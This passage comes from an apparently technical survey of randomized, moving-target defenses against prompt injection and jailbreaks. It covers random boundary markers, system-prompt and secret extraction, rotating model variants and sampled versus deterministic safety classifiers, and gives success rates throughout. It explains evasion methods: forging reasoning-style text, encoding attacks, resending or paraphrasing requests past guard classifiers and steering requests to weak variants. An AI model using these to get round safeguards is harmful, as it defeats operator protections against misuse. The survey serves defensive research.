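The list of 84 pairs is public, and even a private list becomes less secure whenever a marker leaks, because the defense will reuse that pair. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) therefore generates a new pair for each request by hashing the time, a session number and a random value. Each marker contains 24 hexadecimal characters, or 96 bits. Generating it takes a few microseconds, but changing the system prompt with each request can prevent the provider from reusing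 cached computation.

They compared the new markers with the old pool on 16 attack texts. The largest test used an instruction with disguised spelling and an urgent tone, sent 100 times in each mode:

| Attack and model | Pool of 84 pairs | New pair per request |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling, Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 38% |
| Disguised spelling, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |
| Instruction split into parts, Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 13% |

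The last row is based on only 30 attempts per mode, and the difference on DeepSeek is small enough to be chance.

The difficulty of guessing the new markers probably doesn't explain the fall from 88% to 38%. The attack text was the same every time and was not designed to match the marker, and none of the replies contained a marker. The new markers also looked different from the old ones, so they may have been clearer signals. Dorzhiev and Liu did not report a test with one fixed marker in the new format, which could separate the two explanations.

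At a 38% success rate per attempt, the attack would still have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The lower rate matters more for text planted on a web page, where it would cut the number of victims by more than half.

### Why the boundary does not hold

Nothing enforces a marker the way a processor enforces a memory address. The model reads the marker, the warning and the injected instruction as one sequence of tokens, so the instruction can influence the answer without closing the marked section. This is called circumvention in research on moving-target defenses.

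In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models represent the source of a text. Chat models already receive tags that separate the system prompt, the user's message, tool results and the model's own reasoning. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognize the effect of these tags on a model's internal activations. The training texts were identical except for the tags, so the probes couldn't learn to rely on style.

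They then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The probability was 83% with no tags and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text, so the style of the text had almost completely overridden its label.

Attackers can exploit this by imitating the style. Ye and colleagues hid an instruction to upload a secret file in a web page that an agent had to summarize. A plain instruction worked at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models tested. Adding fake reasoning in the model's own style raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. The attack did not need to forge the tags, which the provider controls, so an unguessable marker would have the same weakness.

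Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, tested a marker of this kind on a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. Each input is wrapped in a marker with a new random value and a label for how far to trust the source. Depending on how many kinds of input it received, the model obeyed 67% to 92% of injected instructions with no defense and 0% to 25% with the markers. Each figure comes from only 12 attacks. The markers did worst in a group that included users asking the model to follow a web page containing the attack. In such a case, the marker correctly labels the page as untrusted, but the user, whose instructions are more trusted, has asked the model to follow it.

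Shkolnikov calls the wrapper "only an instruction" and enforces the boundary with a program outside the model. That program chooses the operation and approves actions based on where each input came from, regardless of what the model writes. In this design, injected text can still spoil a summary but cannot authorize a payment. The proof covers only actions and assumes that the program labels every source correctly.

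Stronger attacks have defeated fixed markers almost completely. Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. The benchmark's ready-made attacks worked as little as 1% of the time, but a search tailored to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time. According to *RAISED* (2026), AgentDojo's version of spotlighting always uses the same pair of angled quotation marks, so this result does not directly measure how well a random marker works. However, the same types of attack worked with and without the defense. One common type, illustrated by an attack on a related defense, requires no knowledge of a marker because it presents the malicious task as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked.

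### When the model reveals the secret

Unlike a memory address, a marker has to be in the text that the model reads, and models can often be led to repeat what they have read. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random string of 16 letters and digits in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models never to reveal it. The string had about 95 bits of entropy, far too many to guess. An AI agent guided by a researcher got the string from 296 of the models by asking in various ways, often in a language other than English. A model counted as leaking if it disclosed the string once, so the result doesn't measure how often a model would leak it. The result also doesn't show that the other 67 models were secure, because the researchers had not finished testing 50 of them and had discarded 17.

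System prompts leak just as readily. *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting them from all 41 models tested, in 2.8 turns on average. Operators should therefore expect attackers to learn the wording of their instructions, and can hope to keep only the current marker secret.

A leaked marker is more useful to an attacker the longer it stays in use. If it stays the same for a session, an attacker can get the model to repeat it and then use it in the next message. If markers come from a private pool of 84 pairs and every request leaks one pair, the attacker would see half the pairs after about 58 requests and all of them after about 420. A marker used for only one request is out of date by the time the attacker reads it.

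Dorzhiev and Liu found that one attack that inserted fake boundaries got the model to repeat a real marker in 47% of replies when markers came from the pool, and in none when they were new. But an attack that asked the model to repeat the boundary succeeded every time in both modes. An injected instruction might also refer to the marker by description instead of containing it. That would resemble the deputy attacks on randomized software, in which the program itself applies the secret for the attacker. The experiments did not test whether describing the marker helps an injection succeed.

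Operators can also check replies for secrets before sending them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against an attacker that made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies. Fixed tags around the user's input failed in round 84, after roughly 840 attempts. A filter that blocked any reply containing part of the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attempts.

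That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers detected leaks by searching for exact copies of the secrets and instructions, which is practically the same test that the filter applied. An encoded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) found that models often revealed their instructions when asked to convert them into another format, with leakage above 90% for some formats.

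### Varying the safety instructions

Changing the wording of the system prompt could disrupt an attack that depends on one particular wording. In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) combine this with random changes to the temperature and other decoding settings. They test many settings on harmful requests in advance and give each a probability of being chosen. They also ask ChatGPT to rephrase the system prompt, changing up to ten words at a time, and keep the versions that resist attacks. The service then draws settings and a system prompt at random for each request.

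The tests covered five small open models and used ready-made prompts from four attacks. On the most vulnerable model, the defense lowered the attacks' average success rate from 33% to 15%. A separate test isolated the effect of randomness by comparing fixed decoding settings with random ones, without the rest of the defense. Across the 20 combinations of model and attack, random settings lowered the success rate in six, raised it in seven and left it unchanged in seven. The average success rate was 16% with fixed settings, 15% with random ones and 4% with the full defense. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from selecting good settings and prompts rather than from switching between them.

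The selection method is also unclear. The published algorithm gives less weight to settings that led to more refusals of harmful requests. A defense needs the opposite, so the description may contain an error.

Chen and colleagues did not test repeated attempts. They tested an adaptive attacker using GCG and AutoDAN against Llama 2, and both attacks had a success rate of 0%. But both had also failed every time against Llama 2 without any defense, so the test can't show how well the defense withstands adaptive attacks.

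A service that chooses its wording at random can be less safe than one that always uses its best wording. Wang and colleagues compared five templates on GPT-3.5 with the same list of markers. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best template and 95% with the worst. The best template said where the user's input was and told the model to ignore instructions in it. The worst called the marked area a "valid input zone" and prohibited "external commands", without saying that this meant commands inside the area. If the template were chosen at random from the five, attacks would succeed 47% of the time on average. The researchers used only the best template in their main test.

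Even a single weak wording can matter to a persistent attacker. Suppose an input works 1% of the time under nine wordings and 20% of the time under a tenth:

| Choice of wording | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one of the nine strong wordings | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| One random wording per session | 3% | 26% | 67% |
| New random wording for every attempt | 3% | 44% | 95% |

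Removing the weak wording would help more than changing the schedule, but the operator can identify that wording only by testing against attacks it knows. A wording that resists those attacks may still be the weak one against a new attack.

Like other moving targets, random wording helps most if different attacks work on different wordings. Changing a few words in a sentence is unlikely to achieve this. Optimizing the wording does not prevent tailored attacks either. A defense called RPO uses gradients to find a protective system prompt, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it 98% of the time with an attack trained by reinforcement learning. The successful example they show is an ordinary request for help with a spy thriller that does not mention the system prompt.

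## Rotating or mixing model variants

Rewording a system prompt leaves the model and most of its weaknesses unchanged. An operator can also randomize which model variant responds, so that an attacker whose input works on one variant can't be sure of reaching that variant. This can help even if the attacker knows all the variants, as long as no single input defeats them all.

### A game with two models and two attacks

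*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) treats the choice of model as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker knows the models and the probability that the defender uses each, but not which one will handle the next input. The attacker picks the attack with the highest average success rate, and the defender sets the probabilities to make that rate as low as possible.

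They tested this on neural networks that read handwritten digits, including three they had trained to resist attacks. The first two rows show how often two of those three misread altered images. Attack A is a quick method aimed at the third network, and attack B is a slower one that refines each image over 1,000 steps. The last row follows from the other two.

| Network | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
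|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 2.4% | 20% | 20% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 36.8% | 10% | 36.8% |
| Random choice, 60% convolutional and 40% perceptron | 16.2% | 16% | 16.2% |

If the convolutional network handles a share *q* of the inputs, the best mixture makes both attacks equally successful:

2.4q + 36.8(1 − q) = 20q + 10(1 − q)

This gives *q* ≈ 0.60. Any other value would make one of the attacks more effective. The mixture's worst case is about four percentage points better than the convolutional network's, but the researchers tried attack B on only 20 images, so the gain is smaller than the five points that one image represents.

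The worst case depends on the probability of choosing each network. The best mixture never chooses the third network, and choosing evenly among all three would raise the worst case to 23% because attack B fools the third network 40% of the time.

Mixing helped more on ImageNet, where Sengupta and colleagues used six networks and six attacks, each designed for a different network. In the worst case, the best single network classified 22% of the altered images correctly, while the best mixture classified 42% correctly.

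These figures describe a single attempt. If the service picks a network at random for each request, an attacker can resubmit an image until it reaches a network that the image fools. Attack A would then eventually succeed on at least 36.8% of images against the 60/40 mixture. Neither attack succeeds on more than 20% of images against the convolutional network alone, however often the attacker tries. The mixture is therefore a better defense against text planted for other people's agents, but it can be a worse one against a private attacker who keeps trying.

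### Attacks designed for the mixture

The calculation also assumes that the attacker can use only the attacks in the table. An attacker who knows about the mixture can look for an input that fools both networks, and no choice of probabilities helps against such an input.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied an attacker who can tailor every image to the defender's mixture of classifiers but incurs a small penalty for changing images. They proved that no deterministic classifier is the best defense against every such attack, and that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of two classifiers does better in the worst case. The second classifier in the mixture is the one that performs best against the strongest attack on the first, so an image that fools one tends not to fool the other.

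They built such a mixture for CIFAR-10, using the second classifier 20% of the time. Under an attack on the mixture's average, it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. On unaltered images, the mixture scored 80% and the single classifier scored 83%.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) disputed this kind of result. It showed that the usual attack on the average can miss images that would fool a mixture, and that mixtures were less robust than a single well-trained classifier under an attack designed for them. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proved that a random mixture is never less robust than its worst member. This guarantee is modest, since the operator could use the best member alone, but an ensemble that averages its members' scores can be less robust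 than all of them.

A deterministic vote can also do better than a random choice. Suppose an operator has three classifiers and every attack fools exactly one. Choosing a classifier at random fails a third of the time, but a majority vote never fails. If an attack fools two of the three, the random choice fails two thirds of the time and the vote always fails. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* showed that a fixed vote over enough random draws does nearly as well as the random classifier. The protection comes mainly from differences between the classifiers, and randomness is only one way to use those differences.

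In *Morphence*, Amich and Eshete (2021) tried to create such differences with little computation. They made ten copies of an image classifier, randomly altered their weights, retrained each copy on differently transformed images, and trained half or most of the copies to resist attacks. The system sends every image to all ten copies and returns the most confident answer. After 1,000 queries, it replaces all ten.

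On CIFAR-10, a strong attack reduced the original classifier's accuracy to about 1%, but *Morphence* still classified 41% to 45% of the same images correctly. A simpler attack produced images that transferred better to the copies, and *Morphence*'s accuracy on them was 36% to 39%, about the same as that of a single classifier trained to resist attacks. Both attacks targeted the original classifier instead of the pool, so these results mostly measure transfer. When an attack queried *Morphence* itself, *Morphence* was only two to four points more accurate than the single trained classifier.

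In *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) trained a set of classifiers to reduce the transfer of attacks between them and proposed deploying each one separately. Each deployment keeps one fixed classifier, and an attacker who breaks it learns little about the others.

### How often a jailbreak works on another model

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on transfer between similar language models. It compares 150 models with 1 billion parameters each, built from 25 sets of training data. Each set was used in three separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Two copies of each base model then went through the same safety training, with the examples in a different order.

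The researchers sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model and sampled 20 answers to each. They called a prompt reliable on a model if at least 90% of the model's answers were not refusals. For the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, the last column of the table compares their success on another model with their success on the first.

| What the two models share | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Relative success of the strongest prompts |
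|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Same data, different pretraining run | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A provider can make variants with little compute by repeating the safety training on one base model, but this hardly affects the strongest prompts. Repeating the pretraining has more effect, but still reduces their success by only about 7%. It also takes a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

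New pretraining changed which attack worked best. The most successful of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on another model from the same pretraining run 67% of the time, but only 27% of the time on a model from a new run. An attacker who tests on one variant may therefore choose a poor template for another. Every answer that was not judged a refusal counted as a success, but the judge missed many refusals, and the average success rate fell from 53% to 28% after a correction. The models are also far smaller than those in commercial services.

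How well attacks transfer between different developers' models varies widely. *JailBound* (2026) optimized attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and tested them unchanged on other models. They succeeded 41% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% on GPT-4.1 and 21% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates reflect both each model's general resistance to attacks and how much it differs from Qwen. An operator who chose among these four models with equal probability would face an average success rate of 32%, so using only Claude would be safer against these attacks.

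*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) found that attacks tuned on smaller models transferred well to larger ones in the same family, and that some transferred between providers. An attacker can therefore tune attacks on a small open model without sending any requests to the service.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) partly explains why jailbreaks transfer between models. It compared 20 open models by how similarly they represent text internally. Strong jailbreaks always transferred well between highly similar models. Some dissimilar models also shared jailbreaks, so choosing dissimilar models does not guarantee different weaknesses.

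### One weak variant among three

Suppose a service has three variants, and an attacker's attempts succeed 0.1% of the time on two of them and 3% of the time on the third. The table shows what happens under different rules, assuming independent attempts.

| How the service uses the variants | One attempt | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One strong variant only | 0.1% | 10% |
| A random variant for each request | 1.07% | 66% |
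| The weak variant only | 3% | 95% |
| A refused request goes to the next variant | 3.2% | 96% |
| All three must comply, with independent weaknesses | 0.000003% | 0.0003% |

Choosing a variant at random for each request gives an attacker a 66% chance of success within 100 attempts, more than six times the chance against one strong variant. The weak variant accounts for 94% of the successes, even though it handles only a third of the requests. If each account keeps one variant instead, an attacker with a single account has a 38% chance of success within 100 attempts, which is still much higher than against a strong variant alone.

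Sending fewer requests to the weak variant lowers the attacker's chance of success. The chance of success within 100 attempts is 32% when the weak variant receives 10% of requests, and 12% when it receives 1%. An operator can therefore try a model that may be weak on a small share of traffic without greatly increasing the average risk, but only if attackers can't steer their requests to it.

Retrying a refused request on another variant is worse than choosing a variant at random, because an attacker needs only one of the three to comply. Anthropic's optional fallback for Claude Fable 5 works in this general way, although a fallback model may have its own safeguards or be less capable of giving dangerous help.

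### Requiring every variant to agree

The last row of the table uses the opposite rule. The service sends a request to all three variants and returns an answer only if none refuses. This resembles N-variant systems, which run several versions of a program side by side, but the service compares only whether the models complied. If the variants' weaknesses were independent, the chance of getting past all three would be 0.1% × 0.1% × 3%, or 3 in 100 million.

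Shared weaknesses make this figure far too low. If a tenth of the attempts that defeat one strong variant would also defeat the other two, the attacker's success rate is 0.01%, more than 3,000 times the independent estimate, and the chance of success within 100 attempts is 1%. If 60% would defeat all three, that chance rises to 6%. Chang and colleagues found that a similar share of reliable jailbreaks carried over between two separate pretraining runs, although the share that carries over to both other models could be lower.

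Even with complete overlap, the attacker's chance of success within 100 attempts can't exceed 10%, the figure for a strong variant alone. Requiring agreement is always at least as safe as using the strongest variant alone, while choosing a variant at random can't be safer than that against an input whose success rates rank the variants in the same order as in this example. Requiring agreement takes three model calls per request and leads to more refusals of harmless requests. If each variant wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, the combined service refuses 5.9% of them.

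Transfer can also help a defender who looks for harmful answers instead of refusals. The safeguard in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) runs a request on small draft models before the main model answers. If a jailbreak also works on a draft model, the defender can detect it from the harmful draft, but this method misses jailbreaks that work only on the main model. An agreement rule instead misses jailbreaks that work on every model.

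### Eight chatbots and a filter

*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) proposed an early moving-target defense that switches between language models. It sends each request to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and several versions of Llama. A filter scores the answers for quality and toxicity, removes refusals and harmful answers, and picks one of the rest at random.

In a test with four attack prompts, the highest attack success rate fell from 37.5% to 0%, and the highest refusal rate fell from 50% to 0%. Converted into numbers of chatbots, the results without the defense were:

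| Attack prompt | Harmful answers | Refusals | Other answers | Harmful share if only refusals are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 43% |

The 0% attack success rate in this test came from the filter, which removed every harmful answer. Any way of choosing among the rest would have given the same result. Removing refusals makes the random choice more dangerous whenever the filter misses a harmful answer. For the fourth prompt, it raises the share of harmful answers from 37.5% to 43%.

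A refusal rate of zero is also a doubtful goal for harmful requests, because refusing them is often right. Chen and colleagues did not test the defense on ordinary requests or against an attack designed to get past the filter. The defense needs eight model calls per request. In their later work on FlexLLM, Chen and colleagues cited the cost of training and running several language models as a reason to vary a single model's decoding settings and system prompt instead.

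### Routers, compressed copies and silent updates

Providers also vary their models for reasons unrelated to security. A router may send easy requests to a cheaper model. Some servers may run quantized copies, which store the model's weights with less precision to save memory. A provider may try a new version on a few accounts or update a model without changing its name.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* defines a random mixture as choosing its member independently of the input, so an attacker can't influence the choice. But if a router sends simple-looking requests to a weaker model, an attacker can make a request look simple to reach that model. In the example with three variants, an attacker who always reached the weak one would have a 95% chance of success within 100 attempts instead of 66%.

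Quantized copies come from the same trained weights, so most jailbreaks will probably work on all of them. Even copies with different safety training, which differ more from one another, had nearly the same weaknesses in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. Quantization could still weaken refusals in a particular copy, making it the weak variant.

If a provider trials a model version by keeping each account in one group, retrying from the same account reaches the same version. If 1% of accounts are randomly given a weaker version, an attacker with 100 accounts has a 63% chance of having at least one of them. The attacker must then identify that account or make attempts from all 100.

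A silent update moves all users to a new variant of the model. If the update changes the model about as much as reordering the safety training did, roughly three quarters of reliable jailbreaks would remain reliable. About 61% would remain reliable after a new pretraining run on the same data. These figures suggest that replacing a model with a similar one will not make most jailbreaks obsolete, though developers can do better by training against known attacks.

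Outsiders can sometimes detect which model they are using. Chang and colleagues recorded how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt and used these rates as a fingerprint. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they identified the right pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. At 20 answers per prompt, this would take 1,000 requests, and the same variant would have to answer all of them. The attacker would also need a reference fingerprint for each candidate, which they could collect more easily for open models than for a provider's private versions.

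The fingerprint still matched after the order of the safety training changed, so it is better suited to detecting a new base model than a minor update. Providers sometimes reveal a change themselves, as OpenAI has done with its system fingerprint. If the provider randomly picks a variant for each request, an attacker gains less from identifying the variant, because the next attempt may reach a different one.

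## Safety checks whose verdict is itself random

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and add a safety check that decides whether a request gets an answer. Every check makes mistakes, but a deterministic one makes the same mistake every time on the same request. If the check samples its verdict instead, an attacker can resend a blocked request until the verdict changes.

### Three places for a check

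The simplest check is an instruction in the prompt. SAGE, a defense from 2025, tells the model to analyze each request for harm and then either refuse or answer. The model samples the analysis, verdict and answer as one text, so every attempt also resamples the safety decision.

An operator can instead have the same model judge its own answer in a second call, as in a method called LLM Self Defense. The verdict can still change between attempts, partly because each attempt produces a new answer to judge.

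The third option is a separate model with fixed output. SelfDefend uses a second language model to check whether the request is harmful and runs it at temperature 0, so the same request should always get the same verdict. Classifiers such as Llama Guard 3, which labels requests safe or unsafe, work similarly.

Suppose a check misses harmful requests 5% of the time, and the model complies with 20% of the attempts that get past it. A single attempt then succeeds 1% of the time. If the check draws a new verdict for every attempt, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If each request always gets the same verdict, 95% of requests stay blocked however often the attacker resends them, so 100 attempts succeed on only the other 5%.

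### The same attack with and without sampling

Zhang and colleagues compared the three designs using an attack that disguises a harmful request as a programming task. The disguise follows a fixed template, so every attempt at a given request uses the same text. They sent each of 100 requests 100 times to four open models, at temperature 1 and again at temperature 0. The table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded at least once, first at temperature 1 and then at 0.

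| Model | No check | SAGE (same generation) | LLM Self Defense (second call) | SelfDefend (separate model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 88 → 43 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 58 → 31 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 97 → 77 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | not tested | 18 → 15 |

Greedy decoding makes even an unprotected model harder to break, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted that effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the count fell by 73% with SAGE, from 59 to 16, and by 14% without a check, which leaves a net fall of 59 percentage points. The next table gives the net falls with their 95% intervals.

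| Model | SAGE | LLM Self Defense | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 (44 to 73) | 38 (26 to 49) | 25 (5 to 44) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76 (68 to 85) | 23 (6 to 37) | −5 (−18 to 18) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 (64 to 93) | 8 (1 to 16) | 8 (−7 to 24) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29 (3 to 52) | not tested | 2 (−24 to 26) |

On all three smaller models, SAGE depended more on sampling than SelfDefend did. The smallest of those three gaps was 34 points, on Llama-3.1-8B, with an interval from 9 to 60. On the 70B model the gap was 27 points, but the interval runs from −7 to 60, so the experiment doesn't settle which of the two depended more on sampling.

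SelfDefend's second model always runs at temperature 0, so changing the main model's temperature can't affect the second model's verdict. One could therefore object that this result is true by definition. Zhang and colleagues reply that the definition doesn't determine the size of the effect, and SAGE's net fall was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large as the unprotected model's own fall. They concede that temperature affects the model's willingness to comply as well as its randomness, so the net fall doesn't isolate the effect of the random verdict.

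The net fall also doesn't measure how safe a check is. LLM Self Defense had a net fall of 8 points on Qwen, but the attacker succeeded on 97 of 100 requests. On Gemma and Qwen, SAGE stopped the attack on more requests than SelfDefend with sampling on, and on many more with sampling off. On the other models, the two checks were within three requests of each other with sampling off.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate, deterministic check. Their figures suggest another option: keeping the check in the same generation but making the decision greedily, as Howard and colleagues do for refusals. The experiment did not measure how many harmless requests each check would block.

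No other group appears to have repeated the experiment yet, and all four models tested are open, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The results also depend on one judge model. Its agreement with a researcher's labels on 100 answers was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. None of those answers came from the four models or from repeated attempts.

### Why SAGE protected some models better than others

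With SAGE, the attacker succeeded on 59 requests on Llama-3.1-8B but only 12 on Gemma, although the two models were about equally easy to break without it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model responded to the instruction. Qwen and Gemma explicitly refused in 97% of attempts, and the 70B model in 70%. Llama-3.1-8B explicitly refused in only 33%, and often wrote out the requested analysis without refusing.

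Requiring the model to state a verdict after its analysis made SAGE weaker on all four models, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted that it would help. On Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 86 requests, up from 22. Asking for a verdict without any analysis also made SAGE weaker on every model.

Using a separate model for the check avoids dependence on the protected model. SelfDefend blocked 81% to 82% of attempts across the three smaller models it protected, while LLM Self Defense blocked between 19% and 74%.

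### Rare successes spread over many requests

On Gemma at temperature 1, 99.8% of attempts against SAGE failed, but the attacker still succeeded on 12 of the 100 requests. Fewer attempts failed against Llama Guard 3 (95.6%), yet the attacker succeeded on only 10 requests. The roughly 23 successful attempts against SAGE, out of 10,000, were spread over 12 requests, or about two each, while the roughly 440 against Llama Guard 3 were concentrated on 10 requests, or about 44 each.

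The gap between 12 and 10 is too small to show which check is safer against 100 attempts. Counts this small vary a lot between runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a similar test of SAGE on Gemma, the count fell from 15 to 8. But the nineteenfold difference in the success rate per attempt clearly did not produce a similar difference over 100 attempts.

This also explains how SAGE could fail despite a published average success rate of 99%. In an earlier run with a slightly different version of the disguise, a single disguised attempt on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 4.7% of the time. With a hundred attempts per request, random letter changes succeeded on 3 requests and the disguise succeeded on 67, although only 24 of those 67 produced specific, usable instructions. On Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 22 requests and got usable instructions for 8. On Gemma, the figures were 15 and 1.

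Semantic smoothing, which votes on the answers to several paraphrases, had a similar weakness:

| Model | Success per attempt, without → with smoothing | Success within 100 attempts, without → with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% → 33% | 95% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 33% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% → 3% | 97% → 54% |

On the first two models, smoothing stopped a third of the otherwise successful attempts but hardly reduced the number of requests on which the attacker eventually succeeded. The defense draws new paraphrases for each attempt, so resending the same text triggers a new vote. The test even favored the defense, because the judge that cast the votes was given the original, undisguised request, which a real operator would not have.

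### Searching for a gap in a fixed gate

Resending the same text to a deterministic gate doesn't help an attacker, but the attacker can look for a version that the gate lets through. Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B to separate the effects of disguise and variation. The table shows how many of 100 requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts.

| Text the attacker sends | No check | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
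|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random letter changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| A new paraphrase each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Disguised request, unchanged | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| A new paraphrase each time, then disguised | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Paraphrasing each request before disguising it helped the attack much more against Llama Guard 3 than against SAGE, which the disguise alone already defeats. Against Llama Guard 3, paraphrasing raised the count from 13 to 57, an increase of 44 with an interval from 34 to 54. Against SAGE, it added only 7, and the interval includes zero.

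When the same 100 disguised requests were sent repeatedly without changes, the safety gate, Llama Guard 3, blocked 86 every time, passed 10 every time and gave mixed verdicts on only 4. Randomly changing letters in the requests lowered the rate of getting past the gate on a single attempt from 13.2% to 2.6%. But at least one altered version got past for 53 requests, compared with 14 for the unchanged disguise. Most of the altered versions that got past then failed against the model itself, so the attacker got a harmful answer for only 16 of the 53.

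Varying a request helps an attacker only if it changes something the classifier responds to. Random letter changes got past Llama Guard 3 for 53 requests, and paraphrases did for 86. Against another classifier, WildGuard, letter changes worked for more requests than paraphrases did, 93 compared with 67. An operator can make this comparison before choosing a classifier, without running the main model or judging any answers.

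Normalizing the input did not turn all the letter-changed versions into the same text, because it left scrambled words scrambled. Without a gate, normalization raised the success rate of a single attempt with letter changes from 11% to 15%, probably because the model received cleaner text. The success rate within 100 attempts stayed at 89%.

Repetition would have helped even with a single fixed text. With normalization and WildGuard in place, an unchanged disguised request succeeded 26% of the time on one attempt and 58% of the time within 100 attempts. The gate's decision stayed practically the same, but the model sampled a new answer whenever the request got through.

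*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports an automated search that defeated Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers while learning only whether each input was blocked. Random verdicts would make this feedback less reliable, but a blocked input might then pass when the attacker resent it. *Dashed Line Defense* rejects a random version of its own method for a similar reason, since an attacker could repeat one input until two different outputs appeared.

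### How deployed classifiers reach a verdict

Anthropic's classifiers compare a score with a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small probe scores the model's internal activations as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

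The classifiers compute these scores without sampling, but the answer they score is sampled. Resending a request therefore gives them a new text, and a fixed rule can reach a different verdict on it. The system was still not easy to defeat, as testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

Researchers disagree about whether a check on the answer should also include the request. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) favors checking the answer alone, so that the attacker's text can't influence the verdict. Cunningham and colleagues moved to a single classifier for both after attackers got models to disguise their answers. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against separate checks on the request and the answer, and 2 in 226,000 against the combined classifier. The second rate is about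 half the first, though it rests on only two cases.

Other checks generate their verdict as text. *DARWIN* (2026) compared six open guard models. ShieldGemma computes its verdict from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", while the other five write a label, which is repeatable only if the operator uses greedy decoding. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content in sensitive areas such as biology, then has a reasoning model review it. If OpenAI samples that reasoning, the same content could get different verdicts.

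Temperature 0 does not guarantee a fixed verdict either. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026), researchers sent the same requests three times to each of five text classifiers. One gave identical results each time. Qwen3.8-Flash, running at temperature 0, gave the same label all three times for 98% of ordinary requests but 89% of those containing an attack. The classifiers sorted articles by topic, so these rates could differ for safety verdicts.

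Small variations in score matter most near a threshold. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports that the maker of one commercial guardrail publicly recommends starting review at a probability of 0.35 and action at 0.70. An input that scores 0.70 on one attempt and 0.69 on the next would trigger action only the first time.

A stricter threshold blocks more of attackers' versions, but also more harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff when it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that reduced switches to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests.

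### Combining a gate with a self-check

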